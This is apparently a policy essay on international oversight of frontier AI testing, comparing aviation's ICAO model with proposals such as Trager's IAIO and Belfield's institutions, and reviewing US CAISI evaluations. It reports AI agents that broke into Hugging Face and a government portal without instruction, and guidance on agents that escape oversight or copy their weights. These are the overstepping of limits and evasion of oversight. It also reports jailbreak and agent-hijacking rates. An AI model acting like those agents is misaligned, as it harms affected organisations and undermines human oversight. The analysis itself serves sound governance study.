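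Governments can sometimes avoid this delay by using existing laws. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October without waiting for federal AI rules. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. But these suits concern a consumer product and may do little to improve the testing of frontier models for catastrophic risks.

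The argument for leaving oversight to national governments holds for emergencies, because someone must be able to act within days and only a state can. But it is a poor reason to put off negotiating a treaty that could take ten years, since waiting would only delay the treaty further.

### Several regimes or one

If a world body sets a danger threshold too high, every country that relies on it makes the same mistake. Separate national regimes might catch one another's errors. Suppose each of three regimes has a 20% chance of overlooking a dangerous flaw, and any one of them can raise the alarm. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. To match that, a single body's chance of overlooking the flaw would have to be one twenty-fifth of each regime's.

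In practice, regimes may share a blind spot. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all three rely on a faulty method and miss the flaw. If the method is sound, each still has an independent 11% chance of missing it. Any one regime then misses the flaw about 20% of the time, as before, but all three miss it slightly more than 10% of the time, so having three regimes instead of one only halves the chance of missing it.

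The American states' laws look more like the second case. California, New York and Illinois all apply their frontier rules to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI With New Safety Measures Act* (2026). A dangerous model trained with less computing power would escape all three laws. National institutes could also all miss the same danger, since they test models from the same few companies and write joint guidance through the Network.

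The states have been more useful for trying out different rules. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Only Illinois requires audits, so the other states can see whether they work before imposing the same expense. A single regime would have to require audits everywhere or nowhere, which would make it harder to tell whether they helped.

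Separate regimes also cost more. CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports that Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that conflicting state laws will hurt start-ups. This matters less for frontier testing, because the heaviest duties in Illinois fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. False alarms could be a bigger problem. If three independent regimes could each block a release, and each wrongly blocked safe models 10% of the time, a safe model would have a 27% chance of being blocked by at least one of them.

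However, an international body could work alongside the national ones, and if it wrote its own tests, it would add another chance to catch a mistake. The argument for separate regimes is therefore still a reason not to give one body a monopoly on testing, and it is also a reason not to make everyone's tests the same. Following common standards more closely would make it easier for countries to trust one another's results, but it would also make them more likely to miss the same danger.

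### The danger of a central authority

An international body might also become too powerful. If it could stop training anywhere in the world, it would decide who could build frontier AI, and no other regulator could overrule it. Under Belfield's plan, for example, a country that failed to get its certificate would lose access to the most advanced chips. A group of states that gained control of the body could hold their competitors back. The body would also be an obvious target for spies if it held the secrets of every leading developer.

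None of the proposals from September and October 2026 goes nearly that far. Leaving oversight to national governments doesn't prevent concentrated power either, because a handful of companies and two governments already control most frontier development. The fear of concentrated power is a serious objection to a body that could license or halt training, but it is hard to see how the scientists' registry of security incidents could become dangerous in the same way.

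## The middle position: national testing to international standards

A body that wrote standards and checked how governments applied them would need much less power than one that licensed training. National institutes would still test models with their own staff and secrets, and the international body would audit the states. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed plan of this kind. One of its main precedents is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries.

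Supporters of the middle position want governments to accept one another's AI test results if the testing meets an international minimum standard. Aviation already works this way. National authorities, not the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), license pilots and certify aircraft. Canada accepts Kenya's certificate that an airliner is fit to fly, provided that Kenya's requirements meet the international minimum.

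### The bargain of 1944

In late 1944, delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago to decide how airlines would cross borders after the war. The United States led in building large aircraft and wanted its airlines to fly freely. Britain feared an American monopoly and wanted an international authority to share out routes and regulate fares. The delegates never settled that argument, but they agreed on technical matters such as weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licenses. They left routes and landing rights for governments to negotiate in pairs.

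Under the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), each state keeps complete sovereignty over the air above its territory, and a foreign airline needs that state's permission to run a scheduled service there. In return, states promise to make their technical rules as uniform as practicable. The Convention does not cover military, customs or police aircraft.

Governments could try to divide AI in the same way, by agreeing on how to test a model for dangerous abilities while leaving chip exports and market access to separate deals. Trager and colleagues would also leave out AI that states build for their armed forces and intelligence services. But these lines are harder to draw for AI. Technical rules about testing also affect competition, because a danger threshold might delay one company's model and spare its rival's, whereas no airline profits from an inaccurate weather report.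 Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate than in aviation, where an airliner can't easily serve as a fighter, because the same AI model could find software flaws for a bank or for an army.

### Standards that a state can decline

ICAO's members, with one vote each, elect a Council every three years. An amendment that took effect in 2002 gave the Council 36 seats. When they vote, the members must give adequate representation to the states that matter most in air transport, to those that contribute most to navigation facilities, and to every major region. A state's representative on the Council may not have a financial interest in an international airline, although the state itself may own one. A similar rule for AI would exclude a delegate with shares in OpenAI, but not one whose government was counting on OpenAI for economic growth.

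Two-thirds of the Council must vote for a new set of standards. The standards then take effect within three months, or later if the Council prefers, unless a majority of all member states object. Since the Council has 36 seats and there are 193 member states, 24 states are enough to pass a standard, while blocking it takes 97.

Under Article 38 of the Convention, a state that finds an ICAO standard impracticable, or thinks it needs a different rule, can keep its own. It must immediately notify ICAO of the difference, and the Council must tell every other member. A reluctant state therefore can't hold up the rest, but other countries may refuse to recognize certificates it issued under weaker requirements.

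Requiring governments to disclose where they depart from an international standard may be the most useful practice AI testing could borrow from aviation. Suppose a standard called for tests of loss of control as well as cyberattack. A government with no interest in loss of control could skip those tests, but it would have to tell all the others. National interest would still influence what it tested, but other governments would know which tests were missing and could run them if they could get access to the model.

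Governments don't always report where they depart from ICAO's standards. In a note asking for reports by March 2008, ICAO admitted that the reporting of differences was "not entirely satisfactory". The duty to report also covers only ICAO's standards, not the recommended practices it issues alongside them, as its Council explained in *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)*. The Network's guidance on AI testing is closer to a recommended practice. An AI body that wanted to expose the gaps in national testing would need standards rather than guidance, and probably auditors to find the differences governments had failed to report.

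### Auditing the regulator

ICAO's auditors check whether a country's aviation authority does its job, rather than whether each airline is safe. According to Trager and colleagues, the auditors look at matters such as legislation, licensing and how the authority resolves safety problems, and ICAO publishes how far each country complies. ICAO has little power to punish a country that does badly in an audit. If the Council rules against an airline in a formal dispute between states, members must eventually close their airspace to it, but an audit has no such consequence. Instead, governments whose airports foreign airlines want to use impose the penalty.

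After a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to assess whether other countries' authorities met ICAO's standards, according to the FAA's order on the program. It puts countries that meet the standards in Category 1 and the rest in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can usually keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones. The FAA also won't approve codeshares with them, in which an American airline sells seats under its own flight number on a foreign airline's flight.

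Costa Rica had been in Category 1 since 1996, but the FAA downgraded it to Category 2 after a reassessment in October 2018, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. It was back in Category 1 by April 2025, according to the FAA's list of ratings. Such downgrades were once common. At the start of 2011, 22 of the 102 countries the FAA had audited were in Category 2.

The Flight Safety Foundation also quotes an FAA official who explained in 2010 that the agency gives countries the questions and answers beforehand. Those countries still have to prove that they have applied the standards for a long time. AI testers would spoil their tests if they did the same, but auditors of an AI institute could publish their questions. They might ask whether the institute had enough money for repeated attempts at a task, or whether a company had ever talked it out of publishing a result. They could learn a good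 deal about the institute's independence without seeing any secret test material.

The FAA does this to protect American passengers. Its ratings apply to flights to and from the United States and to codeshares, but not to a foreign airline's domestic flights or its flights to other countries, according to the FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022). A Costa Rican on a domestic flight benefits only if the threat of a downgrade leads Costa Rica's aviation authority to improve. A national government therefore decides where to apply the international standards and for whose benefit.

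### From airlines to AI

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO). Two of the twelve worked at Microsoft, though the report does not necessarily represent the views of any author's employer. Trager and colleagues assume that the leading states will first set up their own regulators, which will license AI developers or do something similar, and make companies liable for harm.

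The IAIO would then work with those regulators on minimum standards for data centers, AI companies and the regulators themselves. It would address only subjects on which countries could agree. The authors expect agreement to be easiest on threats to public safety, while countries could still disagree about privacy.

Next, the IAIO would certify jurisdictions, usually countries. To earn a certificate, a country would have to put the standards into law and show that it could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues take the enforcement requirement partly from the Financial Action Task Force, which judges countries on 11 outcomes in the fight against money laundering and terrorist financing, as well as on their laws. Normally, only the national regulator would deal with companies. It could respond quickly to a violation, and a country with frontier developers would not have to admit foreign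 inspectors who might take secrets home. A country too poor to monitor companies itself could ask the IAIO to do it.

Trade restrictions would enforce certification. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialized chips. Trager and colleagues cite research that found treaties with a trade component much more likely to achieve their aims. That is encouraging, although governments may attach trade penalties mainly to treaties they already care about.

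A familiar weakness of trade penalties is that each government would rather let the others bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A government that kept trading with uncertified countries would then risk losing its own certificate, and members would have to act together to let an offender go unpunished.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major states could start the scheme and that others would join to keep their access to trade. The full report proposed using a global summit to set milestones and agreeing on the structure within six months of the summit. Three years later, the leaders who signed the September statement were still asking UN members to "explore" an institution.

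### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield places Trager's plan and his own on a spectrum. Trager's IAIO would monitor governments. Belfield's International AI Agency, one of four institutions he proposed in 2024, would also monitor companies and large data centers, and might eventually inspect them.

| Institution | What it would do | Main model | Likely members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Review large training runs in advance and test models before release | Licensing in other dangerous industries | Each state separately |
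| International AI Agency | Set standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI | The IAEA | US allies, probably without China |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Deny the most advanced chips to countries that don't comply | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chip-producing states, then any country that complies |
| US-led alliance | Train frontier models jointly | The F-35 fighter program | The United States, its allies and leading companies |

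The first three fit together much as Trager's plan does, with access to chips as the reason to comply. Belfield's penalty is narrower than an import ban and looks easier to enforce. He and his co-authors estimated that fewer than one in 400,000 chips was an advanced AI chip, and he thinks a basic registry could start with reports from six companies.

Unlike the first three, the fourth institution would build AI instead of overseeing it. It would be an alliance of the American government, allied democracies, and companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, and it would concentrate frontier training in a shared, closely guarded facility. Belfield expected that by 2030 a single training run might need five gigawatts of power and that the investment could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, which few companies could afford. Allies could share the cost, and because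 they control much of the chip supply chain, they would have some bargaining power with Washington.

Belfield compares the alliance with a purely private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. He ranks it first on five, including legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and the one for peacefulness is hard to accept without knowing how China would respond to its rivals pooling their chips and money. He rules out a joint project with China because of the risk of espionage and the military value of the technology, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of five phases.

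The alliance would also worsen the conflict of interest in national testing. UK AISI now tests models in which the British government has no direct stake comparable to a developer's. If Britain had helped to pay for the alliance's model, a bad test result would reflect badly on its own investment, and every other member able to check the result would have the same conflict. Governments could adopt Belfield's first three institutions without the fourth, and concern about impartial testing is a good reason to do so.

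### Planes have to land

An airline that wants American passengers has to land its planes in the United States, where officials can inspect them or turn them away. But a person in Chicago can use an AI model on a server in another country, or download a copy and run it at home. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls will have to evolve.

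Their import ban would be harder still to enforce for products that AI merely helped make. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a valve whether an uncertified model helped design it. The timber trade has a similar problem, since a plank from a well-managed forest looks like any other. The Forest Stewardship Council deals with this by certifying every trader who handles the wood. But an engineer can copy a design from a chatbot in seconds and leave no record, so an equivalent system for AI would depend heavily on companies' honesty.

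When a government bans an unsafe airline, that airline's planes can no longer crash at its airports. A ban on the products of uncertified AI, even if perfectly enforced, would still leave a country exposed to attacks by that AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and gained access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal without anyone needing to import anything. Trade penalties for AI can therefore work only by persuading other governments to regulate better, while an airline ban also removes a danger directly.

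Chips are the best substitute for runways. They are physical and hard to make, and they become outdated within a few years, so a country can't easily stockpile them. But a threat to withhold something has no force against a country that already goes without it. According to ch-aviation, the FAA's downgrade of Russia, which barred Russian airlines from starting new American routes, made no difference because sanctions had already closed US airspace to them. China was in a similar position when Belfield wrote in 2024, since American export controls were meant to deny it the most advanced chips. He argues that his agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access. Access would then be a reward, so China would have to believe that the United States would hand over the chips.

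### What counts as a failure

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* requires a state to open an inquiry when a foreign aircraft has an accident on its territory that involves death or serious injury or indicates a serious technical defect. The state where the aircraft is registered may send observers and receives the findings. People seldom dispute that a crash happened, even when they disagree about its cause.

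AI evaluators have few measures as clear as that, and a shared threshold alone would not give them one. Suppose a standard treats any model as dangerous if it completes a simulated network takeover even once, and a particular model succeeds in one attempt out of ten on average. An institute that runs two attempts will miss the danger 81% of the time. The figure falls to 35% with ten attempts and 4% with 30. Two governments could both follow the standard and reach opposite conclusions about the same model because one paid for more attempts.

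A useful standard would have to specify the number of attempts, the computing budget for each, and whether testers switched off the model's safeguards. Governments might resist such detailed instructions, and the methods would need frequent revision as models changed.

An international body could begin with procedures that don't depend on a reliable measure of danger. For example, it could adopt the air-gapping rule from the scientists' letter and have its auditors check that national regulators enforced it. ICAO's audits also largely examine procedures. The risk is that a country could be certified because its paperwork was excellent, even if its tests were poor.

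Aviation's rule on inquiries might be easier to adopt. It would have given Australia a recognized right to investigate the access to its Medicare portal, with American officials as observers. But a crashed plane's wreckage is in the country where it fell, while the best evidence of what an AI agent did may be in its developer's records. Australian investigators would still have needed OpenAI or the US government to hand over those records.

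### Whose market it is

The FAA can hurt Costa Rica's airlines because they want to fly to the United States. If Costa Rica judged that American oversight fell short, it could close its own airports to American planes, but it would lose tourists and put little pressure on the FAA. China and the European Union have adopted policies related to the FAA's, so the United States isn't the only enforcer. Still, ICAO's standards have the most force where a country with a large market chooses to enforce them.

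The same imbalance would be worse in AI, because the United States has the most frontier developers but would probably be denied a certificate if Trager's IAIO applied its own test strictly, since it has no comprehensive federal AI law. Participating states would then have to ban goods that depended on American AI. Governments would be tempted to lower the standard until the United States passed, because few could tolerate such a ban.

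In the invented example of a state that can afford only one of two tests, the state gives up 12 units of protection for its own people if it runs the test that is better for the world. If a standard required that test, a self-interested state would comply only if losing its certificate would hurt it more than losing those 12 units. A small exporter might well comply. For the United States, the harm from losing its certificate would depend on whether other countries were willing to do without its models, which would hurt them too.

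Other large markets, such as the European Union and even a single American state like Illinois, have some leverage over developers. A group of such markets could ask for tests that met a common standard, whether or not the US federal government joined. But they have this leverage only when a company wants to sell something, which is too late to prevent a break-in during testing.

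## How American priorities have shaped American testing

Requiring governments to disclose the tests they skip is worthwhile only if they choose tests to serve their own interests. The US centre is the best-documented case for checking whether they do. Two presidents have given it instructions, and it has published results under both.

### One centre with three names

The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), federal policy at the time focused on AI safety, which included building human values into AI systems. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release, but the agreements did not provide for publishing the results. The institute and UK AISI also jointly tested a model before its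 deployment. It was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*.

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, in January 2025. That June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it new tasks. It would look for national security risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It would also assess "the state of international AI competition" and the adoption of foreign AI systems, as ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements with developers but now also had to track foreign competitors, so a statement in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* was only partly right to call it "the continuation of the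 Institute's core mission under a new name".

The second renaming, in autumn 2026, mattered much less, since it followed from an order that federal agencies use Trump's preferred term for AI. The tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are close to those of June 2025. The centre must concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and compare American systems with adversaries' systems. It must also search adversaries' systems for backdoors and "malign foreign influence", protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation, and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

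The centre therefore has to measure American AI and also promote it abroad, which is the conflict of interest that supporters of an international body worry about. Its task list is also lopsided, because it includes looking for covert influence in adversaries' models but not in American ones. The word "demonstrable" could be a sensible defence against speculation, or it could keep the centre from studying loss of control until something had already gone wrong.

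The name changes are weaker evidence than the changes in what the organizations do. In May 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organizations that advises on measurement. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six working groups for the renamed consortium, including one on chemical and biological security and one on risks and impacts.

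### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025 the centre published its evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4, using 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Some benchmarks were public, and the centre had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the results.

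The American models did better on nearly everything. The best of them solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 across 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average.

The centre also tested how vulnerable each model was to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while it works. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

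Jailbreaking is a different attack, in which the user words a request to get round the model's refusals. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre also counted how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that the DeepSeek models did so four times as often as the American ones.

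Most of these measurements look sound. The centre gave both groups the same tests, and a gap of 94% against 8% is unlikely to be due to chance. Some other claims are less informative. A twelvefold difference in hijacking could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%, and a company deciding whether to use the model would want to know which. The headline claim about cost depends on one American model out of four.

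The result on cyber skill can also be read in two ways, depending on the reader's concerns. NIST counts DeepSeek's weaker performance as a shortcoming, which it is for a programmer choosing a tool. But for a government worried about cyberattacks, a model that is worse at hacking is less of a threat, and the models that were best at hacking in the comparison were American.

### Who chose the comparison

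The centre chose DeepSeek because Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to research frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. Lutnick announced the result as a national victory: "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." He added that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, but the tests could not support such a broad claim because they covered models from only one foreign company.

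A neutral evaluator might have chosen DeepSeek too. Downloads of its models had risen by almost 1,000% since January 2025, so anyone studying the risks to users had good reason to test them. But the centre kept evaluating Chinese models. It published an evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and published evaluations of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026.

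| Models evaluated | Published | American models in the comparison | Test for party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Yes, in four languages |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, several versions of Opus | No |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Not named | No (cyber only) |

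These publications use American models as a basis for comparison. The centre also tested American models for their own sake, but mostly out of public view. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. American priorities are therefore clearer in what the centre published than in what it tested, and outsiders can't tell how much the two differ.

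CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is good evidence that the testers themselves were trying to be fair. According to the report, they used the settings Z.ai recommended and reproduced two of the company's published scores to make sure they had set the model up properly. In mathematics they used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which the scores would have been 5% to 10% lower. They concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download. They also reported that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks had worked on it.

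The testers did treat the two countries' models differently in one respect. When testing safeguards, they ran the American models as the public gets them, with any extra filters the developer had added to the service. They ran GLM-5.2 only on their own servers, and CAISI warns that results from Z.ai's service might differ, especially on security and safeguards. This choice is defensible because a criminal can also download GLM-5.2 and run it without Z.ai's filters. But it means CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 answers more sensitive biology questions than American models applies to the downloaded model, and perhaps not to Z.ai's service.

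The centre assessed Kimi K3 together with UK AISI. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 tasks and that Kimi K3 never did. In The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

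Shen (2026) points out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models in that comparison were unnamed. They averaged 19 points more on ExploitBench than the 57.2% reported for Mythos Preview in the GLM-5.2 assessment, published six days earlier. A slightly different setup may explain a little of the gap, because GLM-5.2's own score rose by three points between the two publications. The most dangerous attackers in the study were American models that no reader could identify. There may have been a good reason to withhold the names, such as a promise to developers of unreleased models. The testers had also switched off the filters that protect the public versions. Even so, a foreign government trying to find out which models threatened its networks learned a good deal about Kimi K3 but very little about the American models, which scored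 more than twice as high.

### Whose narratives

The centre's test for Chinese Communist Party narratives is the clearest case of a country choosing which threats to test for. In a later version of the test, described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, testers ask each model a set of questions and calculate the average percentage of party talking points that its answers agree with. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. NIST warns that these scores can't be compared directly with the DeepSeek results because the centre expanded the set of questions after testing DeepSeek.

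NIST gave American models the same test, which is why it could report a ratio of four to one. But its evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking describe no matching test for misleading narratives that the US government promotes. The results therefore show that the Chinese models repeat the Chinese government's line more than American models do, but not which group is more reliable on political subjects in general.

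Suppose testers asked two models 100 questions on which Beijing promotes a misleading account and 100 on which Washington does. The Chinese model repeats Beijing's account 20 times and Washington's five times, while the American model does the reverse. The Chinese model looks four times as bad on the first 100 questions, but each model misleads its user 25 times over all 200. These numbers are invented. American models might do better on both sets, but the centre's results don't show whether they would.

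The one-sided test has a reasonable defence. Chinese developers work under heavy state censorship and American developers mostly do not, so a tester with little money would look for the Chinese Communist Party's narratives first. To write a second test covering American government claims, an American agency would have to decide which of its own government's claims were misleading, and its director would probably soon lose the job. That is a practical reason for somebody else to write it. A Brazilian or Indian ministry would want the results of both tests before choosing a chatbot for its schools.

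The centre did not test GLM-5.2 for Chinese Communist Party narratives, so that test was not a standard part of its evaluations of Chinese models. By then cyberattack had become the more urgent concern, and a new executive order made it central to American policy.

### A classified test for cyber skill

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, calls for a classified benchmark to measure how good a model is at cyber operations. A model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks its developer for up to 30 days to examine it before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer may refuse. The order gave officials until 1 August to define the threshold.

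The Congressional Research Service's list of bodies responsible for the benchmark includes the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Defense, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the national cyber director. It does not include NIST, the US centre's parent, although NIST helps with a separate scheme under which companies disclose their models.

Because the benchmark measures only cyber capability, it could miss a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. The centre can still test for that under its own agreements with developers, but the order's 30-day review would not apply to it. The benchmark is more relevant to loss of control. An agent needs some cyber skill to break out of a closed test environment, so many of the models that could do so would score highly, but the score would not show whether a model was inclined to try.

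The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could also fail if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the allotted time proved too short. A fellow's proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* identifies another problem, which is that no outside experts can catch mistakes in a classified benchmark. It would have the Department of Defense appoint existing government-funded research centers to check the standards. This would provide a second opinion without showing the test to another country, but it would not widen the range of risks tested.

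There is a good case for starting with cyber. Mythos had shown two months earlier what a model could do to a weakly defended network, and the government's own systems were an obvious target. But the order protects American networks and intellectual property first. Countries with different concerns get no say in the benchmark and no right to see the scores.

### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government took a much blunter step. It issued an export control directive telling Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans.

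According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not give details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and several private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

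Anthropic had a commercial reason to downplay the problem, and officials may have known more than they wrote. Relations between the two were also bad. The Indian Express's *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why* notes that Anthropic had reportedly refused to let the government use its technology for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had put the company on a supply-chain blacklist. Since nobody published the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether a test result, that dispute, or both led to the directive.

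If a jailbreak makes a model dangerous, an American criminal can misuse it too. The directive's restriction by nationality therefore makes sense only if the government mainly fears foreigners, or if export law is the quickest tool it has. Read literally, the directive would also have locked out foreign safety testers, including any staff of UK AISI or an international testing body who were not American citizens.

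The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Some experts told the outlet that the restrictions and the delayed release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had increased demand abroad for GLM-5.2. If they were right, a measure meant to keep a hazardous tool from foreigners pushed some of them towards a model that refuses fewer sensitive biology questions, by the US centre's measurements. American officials had acted within their jurisdiction to protect their own country, but people elsewhere bore some of the consequences.

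### What the centre stopped publishing

The June order also set off a struggle over who should do the testing. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The centre kept testing internally. White House officials had already made it take down an announcement of its new agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

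American officials disagreed about testing. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security to count for more. Others were annoyed that the order gave a new group work that the centre already did. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow American companies down. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's role. American priorities in this period depended on which side was winning the internal argument, and that could change within weeks.

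The centre's leadership was just as unsettled. In April the White House had asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his appointment, which some officials attributed to the quarrel with Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The article, published on 8 November, cites two anonymous former government officials as saying that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

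Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. More money would help, since the centre's budget is still $10 million a year, the same figure the EA Crux Project gives for its initial budget in 2023. Neither group could point to a finding that the White House had altered, but so little is published that outsiders could not check.

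The Associated Press also reported that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", but this holds only for assessments of named models after 23 July. Despite the halt reported in June, the centre published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 on 17 July and Kimi K3 on 23 July. From then to mid-October, NIST's list of AI news shows new guidance and a new program for testing models on withheld data, but no further assessment of a named model.

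Officials had apparently allowed two assessments of Chinese models to be published while results on American ones stayed private. Two cases are too few to prove a policy. The centre could also publish more freely about the Chinese models because anyone could download them, so it had no developer's secrets to protect. But the pattern is what one would expect if the government thought publishing bad news about foreign products served the public but considered such news about American products sensitive.

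### Work on shared risks

The centre's guidance, by contrast, addresses a practical form of loss of control. On 16 October 2026 the centre published ten voluntary practices, written with the NSA and CISA, for handling AI agents that act without instruction. American companies had caused this problem that summer.

The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's rules or escape human oversight. An attacker tricking an agent into misbehaving doesn't count, because the agent is following the attacker's instructions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the AI system is the source of the trouble in a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cyber incident it is the target. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to fit the definition, since OpenAI had not told its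 agents to attack the company. The guidance also covers near-misses and harm outside computing, such as an agent that moves money or operates machinery without permission.

Guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA advises developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". It recommends giving agents as little access as possible, routing their internet traffic through a monitored gateway, and preparing ways to cut them off quickly. It focuses particularly on agents that copy a model's weights or run where nobody is monitoring them. After an incident, developers should notify the government and confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

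A developer in Paris or Seoul could adopt nearly all of these practices unchanged. The weak point for other countries is notification. Australia would not have learned from a report to Washington alone that an OpenAI agent had got into its Medicare portal. The practices are also voluntary.

The guidance grew out of the same AI Action Plan that ordered the centre to evaluate Chinese models. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop that May, quotes the Plan's call to prepare for AI failures to protect critical services. More than 400 people took part in the workshop, and NIST has since planned further guidance on logging, monitoring and sharing evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The same national agenda therefore led the government, for domestic reasons, both to compete with China and to do useful work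 on a danger that every country faces.

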